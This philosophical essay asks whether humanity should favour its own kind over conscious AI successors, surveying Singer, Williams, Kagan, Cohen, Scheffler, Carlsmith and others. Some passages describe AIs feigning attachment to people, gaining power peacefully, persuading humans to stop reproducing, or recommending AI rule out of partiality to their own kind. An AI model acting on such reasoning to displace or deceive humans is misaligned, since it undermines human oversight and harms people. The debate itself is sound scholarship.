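Two interests are equal when satisfying them would do their owners the same amount of good. Jaquet gives the example of Hugh, a human who listens to Chopin, and Pete, a pig who wallows in mud. If both get the same benefit, anyone who cares more about Hugh's pleasure because he is human is a speciesist. The same would be true if Pete were a conscious computer program.

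### What Singer's argument rules out

Singer's principle rules out discounting an interest because of who has it. It doesn't require us to treat everyone alike, because beings with different abilities have different interests. A pig, for example, has no interest in voting. Singer also thinks it is usually worse to kill a person than a mouse, since a person can look forward to the future and plan for it. The principle doesn't apply to things that have no interests, so someone who ignores a chatbot's complaints because she believes it feels nothing may be mistaken, but she isn't a speciesist.

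This allowance for different abilities could count against us. If a successor felt things more deeply than we do and had plans for the next ten thousand years, Singer's reasoning would make its death worse than ours. But his principle doesn't require anyone to build such a successor. If the successors don't exist yet, someone who wants humanity to carry on instead discounts nobody's interests, unless merely possible beings have a claim to be created.

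The philosopher Shelly Kagan came to doubt Singer's argument while teaching it. His objection depends on what "like interests" means. Suppose it means interests of equal size. Now imagine two equally miserable prisoners, one innocent and the other justly punished for a horrible crime. Many people think the innocent prisoner's misery matters more, and if they are right, step 1 is false. If "like interests" instead means interests that are alike in every way that matters morally, step 1 is safe, but step 2 assumes that species doesn't matter morally, which is what Singer was trying to prove.

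Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, replied that Kagan had misconstrued the principle, which was meant to apply to interests of equal size. He also argued that a utilitarian can still justify punishing the guilty, because punishment deters crime. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, since a good reason to punish people doesn't show that their suffering matters as much as anyone else's.

Jaquet argues against speciesism on the grounds that merely biological differences are irrelevant. Skin colour and body shape have no bearing on a person's mind, so they can't affect how much consideration we owe her. By the same reasoning, the material of a machine's mind doesn't matter if it makes no difference to the mind. But Jaquet accepts that some bodily features do make a difference, and that a complex nervous system may be what makes an animal sentient. If consciousness turned out to need living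 cells, running on silicon would be a very good reason to give something less consideration.

### Which side are you on?

The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring humans in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published after his death in 2003. Grau (2016) explains and defends the lecture in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams started from the claim that there is no cosmic point of view, so human lives can matter or fail to matter only from our own. He concluded that people who favour humans need only believe that humans matter more to us, not that humans are important in the scheme of things.

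Critics reply that we need a better reason to side with humans than their species, such as their rationality and self-awareness. Williams asked why those qualities are a better reason. We may value them, but we value being human too, and a critic who says they are simply better is imagining that our talents are being "cheered on by the universe".

This works well against Sutton, who asks people to take the universe's point of view, but less well against Singer. In his teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, the philosopher Ned Hettinger points out that people who deny that humans are more important also speak from a human point of view. The standpoint we judge from doesn't settle whose interests we should count. For example, we can judge from a human standpoint that kicking a dog is wrong because of what happens to the dog.

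Williams also doubted that anyone could be impartial in the way his opponents wanted. He imagined an observer who took on all the world's suffering at once, and thought the observer would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer objected that the observer would feel all the pleasure too. Grau thinks the pleasure would be little comfort, and that no sane person could care equally about everyone's pain. That is probably true of people, but a machine might be able to care equally without going mad, and some successionists would count this in its favour.

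In the best-known part of the lecture, Williams imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are. After studying us, they conclude that the universe would benefit if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. Williams suspected that impartial philosophers would end up collaborating with the aliens, since they couldn't rule out that their wish to resist was one more selfish prejudice. He thought the only question left for everyone else would be "Which side are you on?"

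The difficulty of Williams's question depends heavily on the details of the story. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, raises the question in a story about malevolent aliens attacking Earth. The answer is easy in that case because people may fight off murderers of any species. Alexander's alien fleet has the same drawback as a test of species loyalty. Williams's version is harder because his aliens may be right about what would be best.

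He compared resisting them to a people defending its culture against a more powerful one that wants to absorb it. He knew that such loyalty often comes with "the lies about difference, and the sheer violence", but he thought it could also give a life a rich and particular character. He concluded that there was plenty to loathe about human beings, but that their sense of themselves as a species wasn't part of it.

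Singer answered that the right and courageous thing is to ignore such tribal instincts and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing our species. But if removal really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he said, we should accept it.

Singer's judge acts to prevent something terrible, while Shiller and others want to replace us with beings whose lives would merely be better than ours. Singer counts happiness as well as suffering, so he may find it hard to accept the judge's decision but reject Shiller's proposal. It would also be hard to know whether the judge is fair. An AI that recommended putting AIs in charge might be right, but we would want a second opinion because it could be favoring its own kind.

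The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who also criticised Williams, said that people could resist the aliens out of self-interest even if morality told them to give in. Grau replies that this changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether an impartial moralist could justify resistance. An impartial moralist can justify it by holding that nobody may kill innocent people to improve the universe. That rule would also protect a backward alien species from us, so accepting it requires no loyalty to humans. But it doesn't cover cases where the aliens harm nobody and only ask us to stand aside.

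### Kagan's persons

Kagan thinks that most of us aren't speciesists. In a lecture described in Practical Ethics' *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he gives the example of Superman, who comes from another planet but whom nobody considers less important for that. Kagan concludes that we care about persons, meaning beings who are self-aware and at least minimally rational. One reader objected that Superman looks and behaves almost exactly like us, so citing him is like a white person claiming not to be racist because he has a friend with a tan; an intelligent squid would be a better test.

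Some humans aren't persons in Kagan's sense, including people with very severe cognitive disabilities, and most of us still think they matter more than animals with similar abilities. Kagan's explanation is that they could have been persons if they had developed differently. He calls such beings modal persons, and he tentatively suggests they have a higher moral status than a pig, which could never have been a person.

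Kagan's view gives humans no advantage over a machine that is a person. It might even put us at a disadvantage if status keeps rising with mental ability. Savulescu accepts that, on one version of his own view, cleverer people have more of a right to live. Kagan could avoid this by giving all persons equal status, but then a human and an artificial person would count the same.

McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, asks why it should matter that a being could have been a person but not that it could still become one. If both matter, Kagan's view covers more beings than he wants. McMahan imagines inserting genes into a dog so that its brain grows month by month and it becomes a person over several years. Once that was possible, dogs would be potential persons, and being human would no longer be special. Software is much easier to upgrade than a dog, so if potential counts, we might have to accept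 the implausible conclusion that a simple program already has a claim on us because its makers could expand it step by step into a person.

The Practical Ethics post objects instead to discounting the pain of non-persons, which it considers as bad as discounting the pain of non-humans. It grants that being a person may matter for some purposes, since you can't really be rude to a dog, but argues that what matters about pain is how unpleasant it is. On this view, the suffering of a sentient but not very intelligent machine would count as much as equal suffering in a highly intelligent person.

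Even some defenders of speciesism would accept some machines as our equals. *Slandering Speciesism* includes an exception that would require us to treat all members of a species as equals if some of them could make contracts with us and claims on us. No other animal on Earth qualifies, but an AI that could keep its side of a bargain might. It is less clear which other programs would belong to its species.

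### Species, family and values

People who side with humans may be loyal to a species, to particular people, or to what those people care about. We rarely have to choose between these loyalties because they usually coincide, but machines could make them conflict.

| Who | Same species? | Relationship with you? | Shares your values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who enjoys cruelty | Yes | No | No |
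| A software copy of your sister's mind | Doubtful | Yes, if it is still her | Mostly |
| An AI that has worked beside you for twenty years | No | Yes, if it is more than a tool | Perhaps |
| A new AI that cares about what you care about | No | No | Yes |
| A paperclip maximiser | No | No | No |

Whether loyalty to our species excludes every machine depends on what "human" means. Savulescu imagines finding out that half the people we know are silicon-based and always have been. He thinks we wouldn't much mind, and infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau answers that Williams was using the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics, and that our silicon-based neighbours would fit it. This is a good reply, but it makes it much easier to count as human. If people can be human without human biology, an uploaded mind might be human too, and perhaps also a machine that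 grew up among us.

Belonging to the same species is also a weak reason for favouritism. In his memoir *Bernard Williams*, McMahan points out that different relationships justify different amounts of favouritism. He has a much stronger reason to help his own child than a stranger, but hardly any more reason to help a stranger from his own country than one from abroad. He places shared species alongside shared race, at the opposite end of the scale from parenthood.

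Relationships are a stronger reason to side with humans. Nearly everyone alive is somebody's child or friend, so people can oppose replacing the living without caring about the species as such. But this loyalty weakens with distance, and few people feel much of it for descendants they will never meet. It would also extend to some machines. If an AI had feelings and had looked after a family for decades, the family might reasonably save it before a human stranger.

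Loyalty to shared values extends furthest, since it would include a kind machine but not a cruel man. Successionists can accept this kind of loyalty most easily. But nobody can yet judge an AI's values as well as we can judge an old friend's. Few people love their friends only for their values, either, and you wouldn't replace your brother with a stranger because the stranger had better values.

None of these loyalties requires believing that humans are more important than everyone else. Jaquet describes a view called indexical speciesism, which holds that humans owe one another special consideration, just as Jim owes it to his daughter Jill even though her interests matter no more than another girl's. But the same reasoning would permit machines to favour machines, so people who rely on it can't object to an AI's partiality to its own kind, only to what the AI does as a result.

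### A preference without an argument

In a 2025 post, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery said that she opposes succession because she prefers her own kind. She agreed that a definition of value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify, and she didn't try to justify one. She thinks biology built this preference into her. She also prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and she wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She objects to successionists because they tell people to ignore the preference for their own kind altogether.

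She would accept very gradual change in which each generation comes from the last and approves of the next, as when our ape ancestors slowly became human. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She might even accept a future in which her family lived on as a perfectly faithful computer simulation and its descendants later came out to repopulate the world. Her idea of her own kind therefore seems to depend more on descent than on flesh and blood, which makes her loyalty closer to family feeling than to species loyalty.

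A white nationalist could say much the same about white people. Williams thought the cases differed because racists usually offer false reasons, such as claims about intelligence, while people who favour humans mostly offer none. Savulescu replied that a racist could drop the bad reasons and simply prefer his own race. He is right, and we would think no better of the racist for it. A preference isn't excusable just because it is inborn, either. One reader told Panickssery that people also have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, and that we should resist it.

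Panickssery's preference is easier to defend because acting on it now may hurt nobody. A government that tried to stop any more black children from being born would be attacking black people who are alive now, whereas an early enough ban on conscious machines would have no such victims. This defence no longer works once conscious machines exist.

People who favour humans need a limit on what they may do. A common view is that we may favour our own but may not wrong anyone else. McMahan, for example, holds that he has a stronger reason to help his child than to help a stranger, but that his reason not to kill is about as strong for either. On this view, a firefighter who could save either a human or a conscious robot might be allowed to choose the human, but she would not be allowed to dismantle the robot for spare parts. The same limit would apply to machines, which would be allowed to prefer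 one another's company but not to kill us.

The line between favouring some people and wronging others isn't always obvious. A father may spend his wages on his daughter's piano lessons, but if he is a judge, he may not let her off a fine. Racists have done enormous harm simply by favouring their own people with jobs, houses and votes, and many of them would have said they were wronging nobody. People who control things that others have a fair claim to must be more impartial than a parent needs to be. If humans governed a world with conscious machines, we would often be in the judge's position, and would owe those machines protection from cruelty and a fair hearing.

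But a fair judge can still keep his house and go home to his own family. People could likewise treat machines justly without letting them replace humanity. This would be harder if there weren't enough resources for everyone, since keeping what we have might then mean letting conscious machines die.

### Gentleness and its limits

Besides choosing whose side to take, we have to decide how to treat minds that aren't on our side, or that may not know there are sides. In "Gentleness and the artificial Other" (2024), Carlsmith accepts that a second intelligent species on Earth would be frightening, but regrets that people talk about little else. He wants us to meet artificial minds with curiosity and respect too, even before we know whether they are conscious. His example of this attitude is Craig Foster, a film-maker who dived in a kelp forest off South Africa every day until a wild octopus reached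 out and touched his hand.

Carlsmith uses Timothy Treadwell as a warning. Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, where he petted them and told them he loved them. He refused to put an electric fence around his camp, and in 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures but wrong to act as if they saw him the same way.

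It would be easier to make that mistake with AI, because an AI, unlike a bear, can tell people it loves them back. Carlsmith says that "the AIs will be wearing human costumes", since companies train them to seem human and they may gain by appearing more attached to us than they are. Learning that an AI was conscious wouldn't make it safe. Enemy soldiers have inner lives and mothers who worry about them, and sometimes people still have to fight them. Carlsmith wants us to be able to see someone as an enemy and a fellow creature at once.

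In another essay, "Being nicer than Clippy" (2024), Carlsmith asks what it means to be kind to someone with different values. Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser, and he thinks a strict utilitarian with enough power would be uncomfortably similar, because the utilitarian could always find a better use for our atoms. A nice person gives other people's wishes some weight even when she doesn't share their values. She doesn't kill or enslave them, and she helps them when she can do so without giving up much. Carlsmith suggests that we try to be the sort of beings that aliens wouldn't fear if they discovered they were about to create us.

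Carlsmith sets limits on this. We needn't give weight to a sadist's wish to see others suffer, and we may defend ourselves against anyone who attacks us. Respecting someone's privacy doesn't mean letting him torture digital minds on his home computer. Carlsmith also separates two fears about AI that people tend to treat as one. The first is that machines will kill us, rob us or overthrow our governments, which we already have strong rules against. The second is that they will gain power peacefully and use it for things we find worthless. Our ordinary ideas of tolerance give us much less guidance on the second.

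To show why, he imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips, which they keep in neat boxes in their gardens. A tolerant society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. Suppose the sect starts with 1,000 members in a country of 50 million other people, and doubles every year. After sixteen years it has more than 65 million members. None of them has broken a law, but they can now outvote everyone else and turn the schools into paperclip warehouses. Someone who was always happy to have them as neighbors might still not want to be governed by them.

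## What would be lost if better-off successors took our place

People who feel no special loyalty to humanity might still want it to continue, because they think something valuable would be lost with us that happier machines wouldn't replace. Whether they are right depends on what makes extinction bad, and philosophers disagree about that even when no machines are involved.

Torres sorts views on human extinction by separating going extinct, which happens to people, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it brought suffering or early deaths. What Torres calls equivalence views hold that nothing else about extinction is bad, while further-loss views hold that being extinct is also bad because of what the world would then lack. Pro-extinctionists, such as Benatar, think being extinct would be better than continuing to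 exist.

Torres then imagines a superintelligence with no moral value that ends our species. In one case it persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and the last human dies about 120 years later. If its arguments are good and it coerces nobody, an equivalence theorist has no objection. A further-loss theorist still sees a catastrophe, and a pro-extinctionist is pleased. If the machine uses drones and engineered germs instead, all three condemn the killing, but the pro-extinctionist thinks things improve once the last person is dead. In another case the machine kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Equivalence theorists disagree with each other about this case, because some follow Epicurus in thinking that death doesn't harm the person who dies.

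Torres leans towards an equivalence view, but thinks that dying out could hurt people in ways that other disasters don't. In hard times we comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world, and we couldn't truthfully say that if humanity were dying out.

The verdicts become less clear if the machines that follow us are worth having.

| View | AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value | People freely stop having children, and nothing of value follows | People freely stop having children, and happy machines follow |
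|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the killing | Not bad | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Terrible, and the empty future makes it worse | Very bad | Depends on whether the machines supply what would be missing |
| Pro-extinction | Terrible killing, then a better world | Good | Depends on why humans ought to go |

A pro-extinctionist might not welcome successors. Benatar objects to bringing anyone into a life that contains suffering, so he would also object to creating machines that could suffer. But someone who wants humans to go extinct to protect the forests might accept machines that left the forests alone.

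Further-loss theorists have named many losses, and machines could make up for most of them. They could be happy in enormous numbers, which is all the total-value argument requires. They could finish the scientific work we would leave undone, and if they could tell right from wrong, the universe would still contain moral agents. Mary Shelley's narrator in *The Last Man* mourns the loss of painting, music and philosophy, but machines could preserve the works we left behind. Günther Anders, who wrote about the atomic bomb, thought extinction would be a second death for everyone who had already died, since nobody would remember them. Machines with our archives might remember our dead better than we do. So the usual reasons for dreading an empty future are mostly weak reasons for opposing replacement. Someone who opposes it has to value humanity itself, or show that people alive now need humans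 to come after them.

### Cohen and Frick on keeping what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, better known as a Marxist, defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its relation to us.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) gives two examples of why we might keep something valuable instead of replacing it with something better. Suppose Michelangelo had carved his *David* from a unique material, and could now destroy the statue and use the material for an even more beautiful *Eve*. If only the amount of beauty mattered, we should let him. Cohen thinks we should keep *David*, because agreeing to the swap would treat the statue as a mere container for beauty. In the second example,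 a friend offers a family a puppy that would be cuter and play more with the children than their arthritic old dog. The family would be wrong to put the old dog down to make room for the puppy.

Cohen thought we should preserve human beings both because they have a certain kind of value and because "they are us". The second reason is a form of loyalty, but the first doesn't depend on who is judging, so a machine that understood why people preserve *David* would have the same sort of reason to preserve people.

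This gives Cohen an answer to Shiller, who said it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. Cohen's argument doesn't depend on that coincidence. If we had evolved differently, that other nature would have been the one to keep, just as we would now be guarding a different statue if Michelangelo had carved that one instead. Cohen didn't even want to remove all our bad features, because he suspected that some of them, such as envy, were part of what makes us the creatures we cherish.

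It is less clear which existing thing Cohen's bias would protect. Pugh and colleagues point out that what exists now is a number of individual people, and future humans don't exist any more than future machines do. A peaceful replacement destroys no existing person, because everyone alive lives out a full life. If the bias applies to individuals, it might even favour lengthening the lives of people already here over having new generations of any kind. To object to a peaceful replacement, a follower of Cohen has to treat humanity as an existing thing in its own right.

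Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it into the future. This explains why someone might want humanity to last without wanting as many people as possible. Frick argues that cherishing something doesn't commit us to wanting more of it. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx can want it to last forever without wanting a second one. By contrast, if the point were just to have more happy lives, it would make no difference whether trillions of people lived all at once or one generation after another.

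Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, objects that, unlike the Sphinx, people die. If Frick's point is that we can value humans without making more of them, then we can value them and still let them die out, a conclusion he says he doesn't intend. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees keep growing. The forest seems a good model for what Frick needs, but it leaves open how many trees make a forest and whether they have to be the same kind.

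Machines might be able to carry on what makes humanity valuable. Frick says humanity is special because of its capacities for language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art and science, and its sense of history. Finneron-Burns notes that if humanity consists in what humans can do, it could go on without any humans. She also describes a "Stupid Virus" that takes away everyone's ability to reason, so that people survive but can no longer hold a conversation or write a song. If machines kept up science and music while these people lived on in good health, the machines would have most of what Frick thinks makes humanity special.

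He could answer that he values this humanity in particular, just as people may love one forest and not care for a finer one planted in its place. That position is consistent, and it rules out successors who merely have the same talents. But he would still need to explain why this particular humanity should matter so much.

### Three explanations of the attachment

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a psychological reason to favour things that somebody is attached to. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, and breaking an attachment hurts. This explains the family's reluctance about Jessie very well, and it is a strong reason not to force people out of the world they know. But if the last humans were content with how things had turned out, the break would hurt nobody, and no humans would be left afterwards to miss us.

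Someone who wants to produce the best outcome can explain Cohen's cases without adopting his bias. According to *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), historical significance can be part of what makes a thing valuable, so the replacement may not be better. Pugh and colleagues support the idea with another version of their story, in which Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* and thinks of something better that he could make only by destroying it. Most people would mind this less than destroying *David*, because people have admired *David* for five centuries, while *Eve* has no history. No new machine could match humanity's history of about 300,000 years. But it could belong to the same history, since we would have made it, and after ten thousand years it would have a considerable history of its own.

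Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers what he calls object-affecting conservatism. Roughly, destroying a valuable thing is bad for that thing, whereas nothing loses out if a better one never exists. The idea resembles a person-affecting view but also covers statues and woods. If it also covers humanity, a gentle replacement could be bad even though no individual person loses anything. Many people will doubt that a species can suffer a loss beyond the losses of its members, and that doubt seems reasonable.

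### How much the reason weighs

Cohen never claimed that we must always preserve valuable things. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him telling readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour this truth when it conflicts with others, though he did say that justice always comes first. Pugh and colleagues add that if Jessie were blind, deaf and in pain, the family might be right to let her go, but they should still be sad. So a person could accept everything Cohen says, decide that the successors would be so much better that replacement was worth it, and carry it out with regret.

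But Cohen's reason often doesn't conflict with making something better. If Michelangelo had enough material for both statues, he could carve *Eve* and leave *David* alone. Similarly, humans and successors can both exist if there is room for both. On Shulman and Bostrom's figures, keeping 0.01 per cent of resources for people reduces the total value by about 0.01 per cent. Someone who accepts those figures and gives humanity's existence any more weight than that should keep both. Once the machines exist and are valuable, Cohen's bias is also a reason to protect them from better machines and from humans who want the land back.

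Shiller might offer his token number of humans in small communities, but that probably wouldn't satisfy Cohen. He wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its essential character, even if some things about it changed. Installing electricity didn't harm that character, but Pugh and colleagues think that turning the chapel into a gym would. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, just able to feed themselves and have children but unable to rebuild the population. She thinks humanity would be over even though the species hadn't died out. A few hundred well-fed people on display to machine visitors would be better off than that couple, but it isn't obvious that they would be carrying on what humanity has been doing. A conservative would want enough people, with enough freedom, to have their own politics, music and quarrels. That might take more resources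 than Shiller's communities, but still only a tiny share of what a galaxy-wide civilisation would have.

### Who comes after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler considered how the prospect of extinction would affect people alive before it. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means other people living on after we die, he asks you to imagine that you will live to a normal age, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. He expects that you would lose heart in much of what you do. Part of the horror is that your friends would die in the disaster, so he also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile. Nobody there has to die early, but he thinks most people would still despair.

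In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that, in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. We can care about things while knowing that we will die, but caring would be much harder if we knew that humanity was about to disappear. Mogensen makes a related point in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observing that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, many of them horribly and too soon. These deaths seem to differ from extinction because other people will live on afterward.

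Suppose people have their last babies this year, and everyone knows that kind, conscious machines will inherit the Earth. Would those machines be an adequate substitute for future generations of people?

A cancer researcher would lose part of her purpose. Most people who get cancer are over sixty, so a treatment that took forty years to develop could still help people born this year. Basic research that might lead to a treatment in 150 years would come too late for any human patient. The machines could admire her discoveries about cells, but she went into medicine to help people with cancer, which machines don't get. She might lose that purpose even if humanity survived, because machines might cure cancer before she did.

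A composer might lose less, because machines could still listen to her music. *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (Trisel, 2004) describes the common wish to leave something that other people will appreciate, and that won't just sit on a desolate planet. Machines could fulfil that wish if they consciously heard her symphony, but not if they only stored and analysed it. Even conscious machines could miss a good deal. A requiem, for example, is for people who have buried someone and expect to die themselves. But orchestras in Tokyo play Brahms beautifully, though he came from another culture, and machines that had learned from human music might also understand it better than we fear. She would lose more if she loved singing in a choir every Thursday. Scheffler says that part of valuing something is wanting it to last, and many of the things he lists, such as singing, dancing and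 family celebrations, exist only while people do them.

If this year's babies were the last, a couple whose daughter was one of them would still want her to be happy, and she might be. Machines could be good company and excellent nurses. But at eighty she would be one of the youngest people alive, and the last school would have closed about sixty years earlier. If her parents had hoped for grandchildren, they might come to love a particular machine that she had brought up, but the news that machines in general were flourishing would not make up for having no grandchildren.

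Artificial heirs would satisfy some of the hopes that Scheffler describes and not others. A person who cared mostly about science or art might hardly mind being succeeded by them, and Moravec evidently doesn't. Scheffler's argument depends on what people care about, which could change. If humanity dwindled over a thousand years, later generations might take machine heirs for granted and live quite happily. The argument is much stronger against a sudden end than a distant one. Scheffler discusses Alvy Singer, the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Most of us know that humanity can't last forever, and we carry on with our work anyway. Trisel thinks it is a mistake to judge our efforts by whether they last.

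### Lenman and Finneron-Burns

James Lenman doubts that human extinction is bad in itself. It will happen at some point, and in "On Becoming Extinct" (2002) he argued that, from a timeless and impersonal standpoint, it is hard to see why it should happen later rather than sooner. He saw no good reason why having more generations should be better if having more people at any one time isn't. He also denied that human history has a natural shape, like the plot of a novel, that an early end would spoil. He thought we do have reasons to care about extinction, but that they belong to particular generations, with their own children and unfinished work.

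Frick's distinction between keeping a thing and multiplying it is a reply to the point about generations. Someone can consistently want the Sphinx to stand for another thousand years without wanting a second one. But the reply works only for someone who already accepts that humanity is something to keep, and Lenman could reject that premise.

Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion in her 2017 paper "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" She used T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, under which an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People who never exist can't reject rules, so allowing humanity to end wrongs someone only if it harms people who do exist, for instance through pain, early death or distress.

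The distress people would feel in a world without children could matter a great deal here. If Scheffler is right about that distress, they could reject a rule that let others bring such a world about, without claiming that the species has any value of its own. They would have no such complaint if they had chosen the ending and were happy with it. Machines that nobody has built can't reject a rule, so on this view they have no claim on us to make way for them. They have no such claim on Lenman's view either, since he finds no timeless reason to add more lives.

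### When people become the successors

The successors discussed so far are separate beings from us. If people become the successors themselves, by enhancement, merging or uploading, it is harder to say whether anyone has ceased to exist, because that depends on what we are. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* compares two families of answers. One holds that each of us is a living organism, and the other that each of us is a mind, which might outlast the organism or end before it. Machines can keep a body alive after its mind has gone, and most people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would wake up in the new one.

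Views of the second kind differ on whether a mind needs a living brain. Some people go further and say a person is a pattern of information, which could in principle run on anything.

| What you are | Replace everything except the brain | Replace the brain too, bit by bit | Scan the brain, destroy it and run a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organism | You die | You die | You die |
| A mind that needs a living brain | You survive | You die at some stage | You die |
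| A mind that can run on other hardware | You survive | You survive | Unclear, because the physical link breaks |
| A pattern | You survive | You survive | You survive, perhaps more than once |

The organism view can be hard to accept. Sauchelli imagines that the environment collapses and people survive by replacing everything in their bodies except the brain or nervous system. They still remember their childhoods, and later they decide to return to biological bodies. The organism view implies that humanity was extinct in the meantime, which few people who worry about extinction would say. Views about minds have odd results too. If we last only as long as our memories do, an event that wiped everybody's memory would be an extinction, even if all eight billion human bodies were still alive. Sauchelli also doubts that digital machines can have our kind of consciousness. If they can't, uploading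 would kill people on most views about minds, though everyone might believe it had worked.

Survival alone also wouldn't preserve what Cohen wanted to keep. He described a man who gradually replaces bits of his flesh, including bits of his brain, with perfect artificial parts, and called it "surely a ghastly scenario". The slow pace evidently didn't reassure him. Pugh and colleagues agree that pace isn't the main thing. A modern glass tower in the middle of All Souls, however beautiful, would be out of place even if builders took a century over it, while electricians can wire a college tastefully in a week. They think a change respects what exists if it is "organic", meaning it keeps enough of the thing's form, function and connection with its past, though they admit that this is hard to define.

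They also distinguish improving something from replacing it. A husband whose envy is wrecking his marriage might take a drug to reduce it, and his wife could want him to because she loves him. Leaving him for a less envious man would be a different matter. So Cohen's bias is compatible with much enhancement, and even favours treatments that stop ageing, since those preserve the people we have. It counts against changes so large that people would no longer see the result as part of the same story. Gradual change could produce such a result through a long series of steps that each looked organic, and nobody has shown where in the series to stop.

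In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar objected to drastic enhancement because, he argued, an experience that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. If so, a human who becomes something very different may lose most of what made her life good, even if she survives and the new being is delighted with the change. For example, the pleasure of finally playing a difficult piece after a winter of practice would mean nothing to a mind that could play anything on the first try, though such a mind might have magnificent pleasures of its own.

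If Agar is right, calculations that score a human life at 1 and a digital life at 5 are suspect, because they put two kinds of good on a single scale. But his claim doesn't show that our goods are better, and it may not even show that they should continue. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, discuss the philosopher Timothy Murphy, who also thinks that what is good for one kind of being needn't be good for another. Murphy concludes that the benefits of human life give us no reason to perpetuate it, because they matter to the people who have them, and if there were no people, nobody would lack them. Growing up is also a problem for Agar's view. A six-year-old would see little good in the life of a contented forty-year-old accountant, but we don't usually think that is a reason not to grow up.

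### Heirs for a doomed species

Lavazza and Vilaça avoid choosing between humans and better successors. They think humanity is valuable and we should try to save it, but if runaway climate change or an incurable virus were going to kill everyone anyway, they would want artificial successors ready to carry on some of what we value. A follower of Cohen could agree, because although he would object to breaking up *David* for the sake of *Eve*, he would have no reason to refuse a good copy of *David* if the original were already crumbling to dust.

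Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot can learn to become her dying daughter. Humanoid robots would study particular people and pick up their voices, habits, knowledge and affections. People would also record their memories for the robots as stories, images and sounds. Since there probably couldn't be billions of these robots, someone would have to choose whom to copy and which traits to pass on. Lavazza and Vilaça think voters and politicians would never agree, and propose giving the choice to a machine-learning system trained to look for whatever would help the new society flourish.

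This is the least convincing part of the plan. Somebody has to define flourishing for the system, and people who couldn't agree on which traits to keep are unlikely to agree on that. Lavazza and Vilaça themselves wonder whether a world of kind, submissive Klaras would be the best possible one, or whether a good society needs a few tougher characters.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary published in reply to Lavazza and Vilaça, objects that they accept extinction too readily and that the effort of creating successors would do more good if it went into prevention. A hostile superintelligence that threatened humanity might also stop the successors from ever starting up. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors could fight it off. The commentator answers that friendly machines strong enough to do that could presumably have saved the humans too. Still, the commentary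 grants that refusing to plan for the worst would be irresponsible. Preparing successors as a backup looks sensible if it takes few resources, but less so if it takes skilled people away from prevention.

The deeper disagreement is over consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça think their robots would probably not be conscious as we are but would still preserve part of our value, because they could behave well and add to knowledge. The commentator asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, aware of nothing, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished a great novel that no conscious being would read. Few of us would, and a planet of such sleepwalkers seems no more attractive.

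If the successors were conscious, the commentator would find the plan much more appealing. If they also continued our individual minds, extinction might even be "benign", since people would outlive their species. Robots that felt nothing could still be useful in one way, much as a seed bank is. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that they might restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms, until creatures like us existed again.

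## What a successor would need in order to be worth supporting

Lavazza and Vilaça would accept heirs that behaved well even if they felt nothing, but their critic would not. Successionists also disagree about whether a successor must be able to feel. Nearly all of them think a paperclip maximiser would be a bad heir, so they need a test that rules it out but that some better machine could pass.

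The shortest test is the title of The Trajectory's podcast interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. The podcast's host, Dan Faggella, discussed two traits of a worthy successor in another interview, Wright's *AI After Us* (2026). He wants it to be conscious, so that the flame humanity carries doesn't go out, and to be able to keep growing, which he calls autopoiesis, a word from biology. He wants it to grow because most of what is valuable in the universe may be beyond anything humans can discover, and a successor that stayed the same would never find it.

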